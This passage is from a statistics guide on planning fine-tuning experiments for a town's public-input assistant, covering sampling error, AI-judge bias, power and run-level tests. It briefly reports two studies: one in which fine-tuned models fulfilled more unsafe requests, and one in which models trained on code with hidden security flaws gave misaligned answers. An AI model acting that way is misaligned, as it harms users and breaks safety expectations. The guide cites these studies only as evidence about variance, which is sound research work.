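For a fixed set of questions, the answer-sampling error follows from a short calculation. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a model gives both sides on question $i$. Counting a two-sided answer as 1 and any other as 0, the result of one answer has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging $K$ independent answers divides this by $K$. The run score is the average over $N$ questions, so its variance is the sum of the questions' variances divided by $N^2$:

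$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}=\frac{w}{NK}$$

where $w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the questions. The answer-sampling error is the square root,

$$\sqrt{\frac{w}{NK}}$$

If $w$ is 0.16, then with 400 questions and one answer to each, the error is $\sqrt{0.16/400} = 0.02$, or 2 points. Four answers to each question halve the error to 1 point, and each further halving also takes four times as many answers.

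If the model had the same 42% chance of giving both sides on every question, $w$ would be $0.42 \times 0.58$, or about 0.24. It is lower here because the model nearly always does so on some questions and hardly ever on others.

The developer can estimate $w$ by asking every question twice and halving the share of questions on which the two results differ. If they differ on 128 of the 400 questions, or 32%, the estimate is 0.16. With $K > 2$ answers per question, the developer computes the variance of the results on each question, dividing by $K-1$, and averages these variances.

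This is much more precise than comparing a few total scores. In a simulated example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, with 100 questions and five answers to each, the estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual questions. The shortcut works only because the model samples each answer separately, so the developer can't use it to estimate the seed baseline.

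### Why more answers can't replace more runs

More answers don't reduce the part of a run score that comes from training luck. If that part has a standard deviation of 3 points (slightly above the town's estimated seed baseline of 2.7), then the standard deviation of a run score is

$$\sqrt{3^2+\frac{w}{NK}}$$

with the second term converted to points squared.

| Answers per question | Answer-sampling error (points) | Standard deviation of the run score (points) |
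|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.00 |

Asking each question four times instead of once reduces the standard deviation by 12%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than 17%. Averaging two separately trained models that each answer every question once gives a standard deviation of $3.61/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.55 points, which is lower than for one model with unlimited answers. Whether to add training runs or answers still depends on their relative cost.

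Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two sets of harmless instructions and answers, with five seeds for each combination. After each pass through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. A model's harmfulness score was the share of these requests that it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 after four passes, depending on the seed.

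At that level of harmfulness, sampling answers to 440 requests gives a score with a standard deviation of at most 2 points. If sampling were the only source of variation, five scores would typically span 4 or 5 points, so the 9-point range suggests that the models themselves differed. But this range is the widest among at least 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so it is probably partly due to chance. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding didn't depend on the seed.

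Fraser and colleagues also tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. The town's developer should therefore estimate $w$ from its fine-tuned models in both arms, not from the starting model.

### What temperature zero leaves behind

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer-sampling error, unless the developer wants to know how the model behaves at that setting, because it may only move variation from within questions to between them. On a true-or-false test where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 at a temperature of 1. At zero, every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above it becomes 1, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. Sampling more answers to each question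 can average out the variation within questions, but not the variation between them.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows the same trade-off on a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

A more serious problem for the town is that temperature zero can hide or exaggerate a real change. Suppose the new principle raises the chance of a two-sided answer from 20% to 40% on 100 of the 400 questions. At an ordinary temperature, the expected score rises by 5 points. At zero, the score doesn't change, because a one-sided answer is still more likely on all 100. If the chance had instead gone from 40% to 60%, the score at zero would have risen by 25 points. This example treats each answer as a single choice between two options. A real answer involves hundreds of next-word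 choices, but temperature zero can hide or magnify small changes in probability in the same way. The developer should test the assistant at its normal temperature, since that is how residents will use it.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

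The answers varied because the server's load varied. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many requests are arriving. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. When the researchers used operations that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the system. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42.

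Most of these differences in wording wouldn't change whether an answer gives both sides, but some might. The developer can check by asking a model the same questions twice at temperature zero and comparing the scores. Alternating requests between the two arms also helps. If the old models answered on a quiet night and the new ones on a busy morning, server load would differ systematically between the arms.

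### Errors in marking

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how consistent AI judges are by having two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and on 28% of the tasks more than 20% did. Judges needed 11 verdicts per pair for the majority to match the 50-verdict result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so judges would probably be more consistent on clearer cases.

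The town doesn't need 11 verdicts on every answer, because it needs a reliable average over 400 questions and not a reliable verdict on each. Extra judging is usually better spent on new answers. Suppose that of the 0.16 in $w$, 0.12 comes from differences between answers and 0.04 from inconsistent marking. Marking one answer to each question four times gives an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12+0.04/4}{400}}$$

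or 1.8 points. Marking four different answers once each takes the same number of judgements and gives an error of 1 point.

#### When the judge leans one way

Averaging a judge's scores doesn't remove its consistent bias. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models answered a set of conversational questions and scored one another's answers out of 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. An older Qwen model gave its own answers 8.02, which tied for first place in its scoring. Claude gave those answers 5.99, and the five judges' combined scores ranked them last.

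Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating several judges so that each marks an equal share of the answers. This costs no more than using one judge. With five judgements per question, rotation picked a different top model from the full panel 20% of the time, compared with 51% for a single judge. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In the town's case, each question should also have the same judges in both arms.

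A judge that makes the same kinds of errors in both arms tends to shrink a real effect. Let $\theta$ be the true share of two-sided answers, $q_1$ the chance that the judge recognises a two-sided answer, and $q_0$ the chance that it recognises a one-sided answer. The share that the judge marks as two-sided is then

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.8, true shares of 42% and 47% are measured as 49.4% and 52.9%, so a real difference of 5 points appears as 3.5 points.

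Errors that differ between the arms are more dangerous. Suppose that the new principle only teaches the model to add "though some residents disagree", and that the judge sometimes counts this as a second side. If $q_0$ falls to 0.7 for the new arm while the true share stays at 42%, the measured share will be 55.2% in the new arm and 49.4% in the other, a rise of 5.8 points that doesn't exist. This false rise would appear in every run, so training more models would make the developer more confident in it.

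Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind when comparing Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge scored it 12.7 points less accurate and another 11.5 points less, because both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. On mathematics, where the models were almost equal, the judges' scores showed gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points, nearly as large as the effect the town is looking for. The town's two arms share a starting model, so the judge's errors should be more alike across them than they were across Gemma and Qwen, but the developer has to check this.

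#### Checking the judge against people

To calibrate the judge, the developer has people mark a random sample of the same answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these human marks to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, and then solve the equation above for the true share:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the old arm, this turns 49.4% back into 42%. Each arm needs its own estimated error rates, because using one set for both assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both, which is in doubt. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in the biology comparison, the estimates got worse, at 33.0 and 21.8 points in Qwen's favour.

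*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler correction that subtracts the average gap between the judge's marks and human marks. Fiedler used a refined version with separate human marks for each model. It correctly showed Gemma ahead in biology but put its lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true size, and no correction fully made up for such a poor judge.

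Even with a better judge, the correction needs many human-marked answers. A judge with the error rates above is wrong on about 16% of the old arm's answers. The correction to the difference would have a standard error of 3.9 points with 200 human-marked answers from each arm, and 1.7 points with 1,000. A small sample is therefore enough to detect a large bias but not to correct a small one reliably, and improving the judge's instructions may be a better use of the effort.

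Human markers should not know which arm an answer came from, and the AI judge's prompt shouldn't identify it either. A marker who expects the panel's model to be more balanced may score its borderline answers more generously. The developer can remove model names and shuffle the answers from all runs of both arms together, so that a marker who grows stricter during the day does so for both arms. Blinding can't hide differences in style, which is another reason to calibrate each arm separately.

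If the metric is a win rate, the order of the two answers also matters. With one of Yagubyan's judges, the answer listed first won the majority on 21 of the 29 tasks. This is weak evidence of a bias towards the first position, because Yagubyan doesn't make clear whether the count followed an answer's position or the answer itself. Such a bias is easy to guard against, though. Choosing the order at random stops it from consistently favouring one arm, and showing every pair in both orders balances it exactly. The developer should also allow ties, because Yagubyan's judges often picked a winner between answers they scored almost equally when marking them separately.

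Some choices affect the result without adding random noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the temperature, the model and the scoring method among these, and recommends reporting how much the result depends on them. Yagubyan found that rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. The town's developer can rescore a sample from both arms with reworded instructions and with a judge from another company. If the new arm's lead shrinks from 5 points to 1 when the judge changes, the developer needs to check which answers the judges disagree about before training more models.

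## Deciding how many runs to train

Scoring each model more precisely can't make up for training too few models, so the town's developer has to decide on the number before training starts.

An experiment can show an effect that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Statistical power is the probability that the result will pass the chosen significance test if there is a real effect of a given size. At 80% power, the experiment has a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size.

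Small experiments are prone to both false positives and missed effects. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running robot and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated error rates from *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. At those rates, researchers who train one run per arm would declare a false improvement about one time in ten and miss three in four real ones.

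A power calculation requires a particular effect size, and the developer should use the smallest one that would matter to the panel. If the panel's members say that a rise of less than 5 points would not be worth the trouble of consulting them, that size is 5 points.

### The calculation

With $n$ runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Solving for $n$ gives

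$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

- $n$ is the number of runs in each arm.
- $\Delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of run scores within an arm.
- $z_{\alpha/2}$ depends on the significance level, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%.
- $z_{\beta}$ depends on the power, and is 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%.

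If training luck has a standard deviation of 3 points and each model answers every question four times, $\sigma$ is 3.16 points. For a 5-point effect,

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 3.16}{5}\right)^2 \approx 6.3$$

which rounds up to 7 runs per arm. This is slightly too few, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known, while the real test has to estimate it from a handful of runs and sets a stricter threshold to compensate. A common correction adds $z_{\alpha/2}^2/4$, or about 1, which brings the figure to 8. Seven runs per arm would give about 77% power and eight give about 84%.

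The number of runs needed grows with the square of $\sigma/\Delta$, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for their Greek models, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power. They would have needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, and both were beyond their budget. For reinforcement learning runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives 16 runs per arm for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points, at 80% power.

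A developer with a fixed budget can turn the question round and ask what it could detect. For the town, with 80% power:

| Runs per arm | Smallest detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 2.9 |

With three runs per arm, the developer would detect a true 5-point effect only about three times in ten. A gap typically has to exceed 7 points to be significant with so few runs, so an experiment that is too small tends to exaggerate the effects it finds.

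Reducing $\sigma$ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that a version of one model stored at lower numerical precision had about a third of the original's standard deviation between runs, which cut the runs needed from 56 to about 7. Alderete and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of their LoRA models from 1.99 to 0.65 points by choosing a better learning rate. Both changes alter the recipe, so they help the town only if the developer would also use them for the released assistant. A less noisy metric avoids this drawback. For example, counting arguments for the less favoured side, where the expected change was 2.5 standard deviations, would require only 4 runs per arm. Sharing seeds between the arms multiplies the required number of runs by about $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs.

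### Planning with an uncertain spread

The value of $\sigma$ usually comes from a pilot of repeated runs, and a small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate. The town's eight pilot runs had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 6.3.

| True standard deviation (points) | Runs per arm for 80% power | Power with 8 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4 | 99% |
| 3.16 | 8 | 84% |
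| 4.5 | 14 | 54% |
| 6.3 | 26 | 31% |

The eight planned runs could therefore be twice as many as necessary or less than a third of the number needed. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, which is not unusual for a pilot of that size, and the researcher plans 7 runs per arm when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

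Twenty pilot runs would cost the town more than the experiment. A cheaper precaution is to plan for a pessimistic value of $\sigma$. If the developer uses the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval, 4.2 points, the plan calls for 13 runs per arm.

The formula also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained an AI agent to correct its mistakes when operating websites. On the hardest correction, about 40% of ten runs clustered near a success rate of 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. A test for two clusters gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With only five runs, the p-value was 0.38. If some runs fail outright, a change in input might alter how often that happens rather than shift every score by a few points. The developer should then simulate the experiment with failures included, because the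 formula may suggest too few runs.

### The cost of showing that little changed

If the eight runs per arm show no significant difference, the panel may still have had an effect, because the interval around the estimated difference may include changes that matter. To claim that the panel had little effect, the developer needs an equivalence test, which requires the whole interval to fall within a margin chosen in advance.

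The margin should usually be smaller than the effect the developer set out to detect. A 4-point rise may be too small to justify the cost of detecting it, but few residents would call it no change at all. If the margin is ±3 points and the true difference is zero, the number of runs per arm is

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.645+1.28)\times 3.16}{3}\right)^2 \approx 19$$

or about 20 after the small-sample correction. The figure 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the method runs a one-sided test at each edge of the margin. The 80% power now needs 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the result can fail at either edge.

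Most of the extra runs are needed because the margin is narrower. A margin of ±5 would need only about 8 runs per arm. The calculation assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. If the panel's principle adds 1 point, the developer needs about 32 runs per arm to show that the effect is within ±3.

Alderete and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 400-million-parameter model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They fixed a margin of ±2 points beforehand and trained 15 models with each method. By the formula above, that was enough models given the spread in their pilot runs, if the true difference was near zero. But full fine-tuning scored 2.06 points higher, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so the test was inconclusive. If the true difference equals the margin, the test will pass at most 5% of the time, however many models the researchers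 train.

They then tuned the learning rate for both methods and trained another 15 models with each. The difference was now 0.37 points in LoRA's favour, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.75, well within the margin. Better tuning reduced both the difference and the noise.

### Dividing the budget between runs and answers

The developer also has to decide how many answers to collect from each model. Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation due to training, $w$ the average variance among answers to the same question, and $m$ the total number of answers per model. The variance of a run score is $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + w/m$. If a run costs $C_{\text{run}}$ and each answer costs $C_{\text{answer}}$ to generate and grade, each model costs $C_{\text{run}} + mC_{\text{answer}}$.

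For a fixed budget, the standard error is lowest when the product of these two quantities is lowest. Setting its derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{w\,C_{\text{run}}}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2\,C_{\text{answer}}}}$$

For the town, $w$ is 0.16 and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 0.03, written as a fraction rather than in points. If a run costs as much as 10,000 answers,

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{0.16\times 10{,}000}{0.03^2}} \approx 1{,}330$$

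which is a little over three answers to each of the 400 questions. The exact number hardly matters. With four answers per question, the experiment costs less than 1% more than at the optimum for the same precision. With one answer per question it costs about 17% more, and with ten about 14% more.

The best number of answers to sample per run depends on how much a training run costs relative to an answer. If a run costs as much as 1,000 answers, the best number is about 420, or one per question. If it costs as much as 100,000 answers, the best number is about 4,200.

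### Dividing it between panels and runs

Suppose the developer wants to compare input from renters and homeowners, and recruits several panels from each group. Panels from the same group would produce models that vary with a standard deviation of, say, 2 points, in addition to the standard deviation of 3.16 points between runs. The standard error of the difference between the two groups then depends on how the developer divides the eight runs in each arm among panels.

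| Design for each arm | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One panel, eight runs, claim about renters and homeowners in general | $\sqrt{2\,(2^2 + 3.16^2/8)} \approx 3.24$ |
| Eight panels, one run each, same claim | $\sqrt{2\,(2^2 + 3.16^2)/8} \approx 1.87$ |
| Eight runs, claim only about the panels used | $\sqrt{2\times 3.16^2/8} \approx 1.58$ |

Using eight panels nearly halves the standard error without training any more models. With one panel per arm, the standard error could never fall below 2.8 points. The 1.58 figure is smaller only because it applies to a narrower claim.

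In the original experiment, the old arm uses the developer's fixed list of principles, so differences between panels affect only the other arm. The standard error for the general claim is then 2.55 points with one panel and 1.73 points with eight.

Panels are expensive, however. The best number of runs per panel follows the same square-root rule as before:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2\,C_{\text{panel}}}{\sigma_{\text{panel}}^2\,C_{\text{run}}}}$$

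If recruiting a panel costs as much as ten runs, $R$ is 5. To detect a 5-point difference between renters and homeowners with 80% power, the developer would need about five panels per arm with five runs each, which would cost as much as 75 runs per arm, or 150 in total. Ten panels per arm with one run each would give the same power but cost as much as 110 runs per arm, or 220 in total.

None of the sources here measured variation between public panels, but Sahu and Pandey measured variation between batches of training data. They collected three independent batches of their agent's attempts at a task and trained eight models on each. The choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance on the hardest correction, compared with 16% to 22% on two easier ones. These are rough estimates because there were only three batches. When they took subsamples of a single batch, the measured standard deviation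 was half as large (0.18 instead of 0.36), and the near-total failures disappeared. A developer who estimates differences between panels by resampling members of one panel could underestimate them in the same way.

### Cheaper experiments and what they give up

The town's basic plan requires 16 complete training runs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that every way of approximating a large experiment with less computation adds an assumption that may be wrong. For example, a result from a smaller model may not apply to the larger one, and a less computationally intensive kind of training may have a different effect from the kind being studied.

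#### Sharing a control arm

Suppose the developer wants to compare three input sets with the old one: the panel's principle, a paraphrase of it, and a filler principle as a placebo. With eight runs per arm and a separate control arm for each comparison, this takes 48 runs. Sharing one control arm reduces the total to 32. Every comparison uses the shared arm, so it should be larger than the others. Eleven control runs and seven in each of the other arms would also total 32, and would lower the standard error of each comparison from 1.58 to 1.53 points.

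The three comparisons are then not independent. If the control runs happen to score 1.5 points too low, all three input sets will look 1.5 points more effective than they are, so three positive results can't count as three separate confirmations. Comparing the panel's principle directly with the filler avoids this because it doesn't use the control runs.

Reusing control runs from an earlier experiment saves even more, but the developer can no longer claim that only the input differed, because the training software, the judge or the starting model may have changed since.

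#### Smaller models

The developer could run the whole experiment on a small model and assume that the larger one would respond the same way. Recent research on training data gives this assumption some support. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changing the training data generally had similar effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. The closest evidence for fine-tuning is a single check in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), where rankings of selected datasets at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.82.

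The settings used for the small model can matter as much as its size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version gave the better model. They explain this with an approximation for one training step:

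$$\text{change in test loss} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the gradients on the training and test data, and $H$ describes the curvature of the test loss. At a very low learning rate, the first term dominates, so the ranking depends on whether the training data pushes the model in a direction that lowers the test loss. At higher rates, the curvature term can reverse the ranking. When the small models were trained at a tiny learning rate, their rankings of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the rankings from tuned models of 1 billion parameters.

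This remedy may not suit the town, because Wang and colleagues ranked pretraining datasets by loss, and fine-tuning at a tiny learning rate might leave the assistant's answers almost unchanged. The log-probability of a prepared answer would be a better measure than the share of two-sided answers.

A correct ranking from a small model also doesn't guarantee that the effect will be the same size in a larger one. In *BLADE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 32.3% accuracy when trained on randomly chosen data, 37.2% on data chosen with the help of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 43.8% on data chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model itself. Using the small model to choose data therefore produced less than half the gain of using the larger one. In work on public input, Sana and colleagues found that the gaps between their arms grew with model size.

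An experiment on small models alone supports claims only about small models. It is more useful for choosing among input sets and metrics before a full-sized experiment. König and colleagues point out that only larger runs can confirm that a result carries over. With two full-sized runs per arm, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, which could be enough to show that a 15-point effect had disappeared but not to confirm a 5-point effect.

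#### LoRA instead of full fine-tuning

Testing with LoRA might have a drawback only if the developer releases a fully fine-tuned assistant rather than one trained with LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same loss on small and medium-sized fine-tuning datasets, and the same reward in reinforcement learning. This held when the adapters covered all the layers, the learning rate suited the method (about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning), and the dataset was not too large for the adapters.

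Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal behaviour outside the training task. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on code with hidden security flaws, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Over four seeds, 3.4% of the LoRA models' answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned models. The training data and number of steps were identical, but the learning rates and hardware differed. The pattern also depended on the data, since training on openly harmful medical advice caused widespread misbehaviour under full fine-tuning too.

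*Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports a small check comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning across tasks and languages. Their effects had a correlation of about 0.83 and an average difference close to zero, but had the same sign only about 67% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because small effects can easily change sign by chance. Even so, LoRA seems more reliable for estimating an average over many effects than for predicting a single effect, and the town is interested in a single effect. Near-transfer and control metrics need particular care because they measure behaviour outside the training task.

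#### Retraining only the late stages

If the public's input enters only near the end of training, the developer can train the earlier stages once and start both arms from the same saved model. Suppose the earlier stages account for 80% of the cost of a run. Sixteen complete runs cost 16 units, while one early stage followed by sixteen late stages costs

$$0.8 + 16\times 0.2 = 4$$

units. As with a shared reward model, the result then applies only to that one early model. Training four early models and starting two runs per arm from each would reduce this problem and cost 6.4 units.

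Training the finished assistant a little more on the new principle would take even less compute, but it is a different treatment because the principle comes last instead of being on the list from the start. König and colleagues describe a similar problem in privacy research, where researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private text to measure how much a model retains from its original training. This tends to overestimate the leak, because fine-tuning usually repeats the text several times, while a model often does not retain text that appeared once early in pretraining. For the same reason, a principle added at the end could appear to have a stronger effect than it would in a full retraining.

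#### Planned interim looks

The developer could train half the models, test for an effect, and stop if the result is already clear. However, testing at the 5% level after four runs per arm and again after eight raises the overall false-positive rate to about 8%, because either test can produce a false positive. Using a p-value threshold of about 0.029 for each test brings the overall rate back to 5%. If the true effect is 5 points, the developer would stop after the first test about a third of the time, having trained only eight of the 16 models.

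Allowing an experiment to stop early somewhat reduces its power and makes its estimate of the effect's size less reliable. Experiments that stop early tend to be those in which luck exaggerated the effect, so the developer can claim that the panel had an effect but should be cautious about how large it was. The developer can also stop early if the results look unpromising, but will then have too few runs to show that nothing changed.

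Planning these looks in advance is important. When Sahu and Pandey tested whether their repaired agent could complete whole tasks, they found an effect on one of three websites and added more attempts there "to tighten the interval and reach significance". The repaired agent ended with 8 successes in 20 attempts and the original with none in 15 (p = 0.006). The gap is large enough that the effect is probably real, but the p-value isn't adjusted for the decision to continue, so it overstates the evidence.

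Checking the noise partway through is safer than checking the effect. After four runs per arm, someone outside the team can compute the standard deviation within each arm and report only that figure. If it is 4.5 points instead of 3.16, the developer can raise the plan from 8 runs per arm to 14 without knowing which arm is ahead. An estimate from so few runs is rough, so it is better to use it only to add runs.

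## Testing whether the difference exceeds the noise

Suppose the town's developer follows its plan, trains eight new models on each input set and asks every model the 400 questions four times. That produces 25,600 answers, but the sample size for a claim about the input set is 16, the number of models.

### Why the run is the unit and the question is not

Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, describe two ways to test whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. A researcher could weigh five brains of each sex once, or one brain of each sex five times. Both designs give ten measurements, but the second compares only two mice. Counting repeated measurements as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. Lazic and colleagues found it in 46% of 200 published animal studies, and another 32% gave too little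 information to judge.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the same mistake in computing and advises researchers to find the level at which they independently re-randomize the conditions of the experiment. In fine-tuning, that level is the training run, started with new seeds. Extra questions, repeated answers and additional judge ratings only add measurements of an existing model. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise treats checkpoints saved during training as repeated measurements of one run.

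The cost of ignoring this is easy to calculate. Suppose the panel's principle has no effect and the developer trains one model per arm. Each score has an answer-sampling error of 1 point, so the developer gives the difference a standard error of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41 points, and treats any gap above $1.96 \times 1.41 = 2.77$ points as significant. But run scores really have a standard deviation of 3.16 points, so the difference between two models has one of 4.47. The chance of a false positive is

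$$P\left(|Z| > \frac{2.77}{4.47}\right) \approx 0.535$$

where $Z$ follows the standard bell curve. A test that should be wrong 5% of the time is wrong more than half the time.

Training more models doesn't make a confidence interval more reliable if the developer pools all their answers, because the actual and calculated errors shrink together. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated this with two to twelve runs per method. When training noise was large, 95% intervals that ignored it contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were.

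The problem is easy to overlook because differences between runs can be a tiny part of the variation among answers. In the town they account for about 0.6% of the variance among answers to the same question. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for the consequence. If each run supplies $k$ answers and the run accounts for a share $\rho_{\text{run}}$ of the variance, ignoring runs makes the standard error too small by a factor of

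$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho_{\text{run}}}$$

With 1,600 answers per run, that is about 3.2.

A result can change direction between runs. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a self-improvement method based on majority voting, using three seeds and the same 175 problems. In the first run, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11. In the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and in the third it gained 18 and lost 24. Because there were only three seeds, the paper reports this spread and does not give a combined p-value.

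### Comparing the two arms

The 16 invented run scores are:

| Input set | Run scores (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 41, 44, 38, 46, 42, 39, 45, 41 | 42 | 2.8 |
| New | 47, 43, 50, 46, 52, 45, 49, 44 | 47 | 3.1 |

A developer who had trained only one model per arm could have reported a difference between −3 and +14 points, depending on which of the 64 possible pairs they got. The new model scores lower than the old one in six of those pairs and ties with it in three.

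Welch's t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, without assuming that both arms are equally noisy:

$$t = \frac{47-42}{\sqrt{\dfrac{2.83^2}{8}+\dfrac{3.12^2}{8}}} = \frac{5}{1.49} = 3.36$$

The standard error comes from 16 scores and two estimated averages, which leaves about 14 degrees of freedom. The t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.14 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval is 1.8 to 8.2 points. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the input had no effect, is about 0.005. Pooling the answers would have given an interval of 4.0 to 6.0, which is far too narrow.

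This is good evidence that the new input set raised the score. But the interval extends down to 1.8 points, so the rise could be smaller than 5 points, the smallest that the panel said would matter.

#### The permutation test

The t-test assumes that averages of eight runs roughly follow a bell curve, but a permutation test doesn't. If the input has no effect, each model would have scored the same in either arm, so every way of assigning the labels "old" and "new" to the 16 scores was equally likely.

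1. Calculate the real difference between the averages, which is 5 points.
2. Put all 16 scores in one list and remove the labels.
3. Label any eight scores "new" and the rest "old", and calculate the difference again.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight scores from 16.
5. Count the labellings that give a difference of at least 5 points in either direction, including the real one, and divide by 12,870.

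Here 88 labellings do so, which gives a p-value of 0.0068. The agreement with the t-test is reassuring.

The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of runs. Even if every new model beats every old one, the real labelling and the one with "old" and "new" swapped both count toward the p-value.

| Runs per arm | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
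| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

With three runs per arm, this test can't reach the 5% level whatever the results are.

With 20 runs per arm there are about 138 billion labellings, so the developer would try a random sample of them. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the p-value should then be

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

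where $m$ is the number of random labellings and $b$ is how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 counts the real labelling. If none of 999 random labellings matches the real difference, the p-value is 0.001 and not zero.

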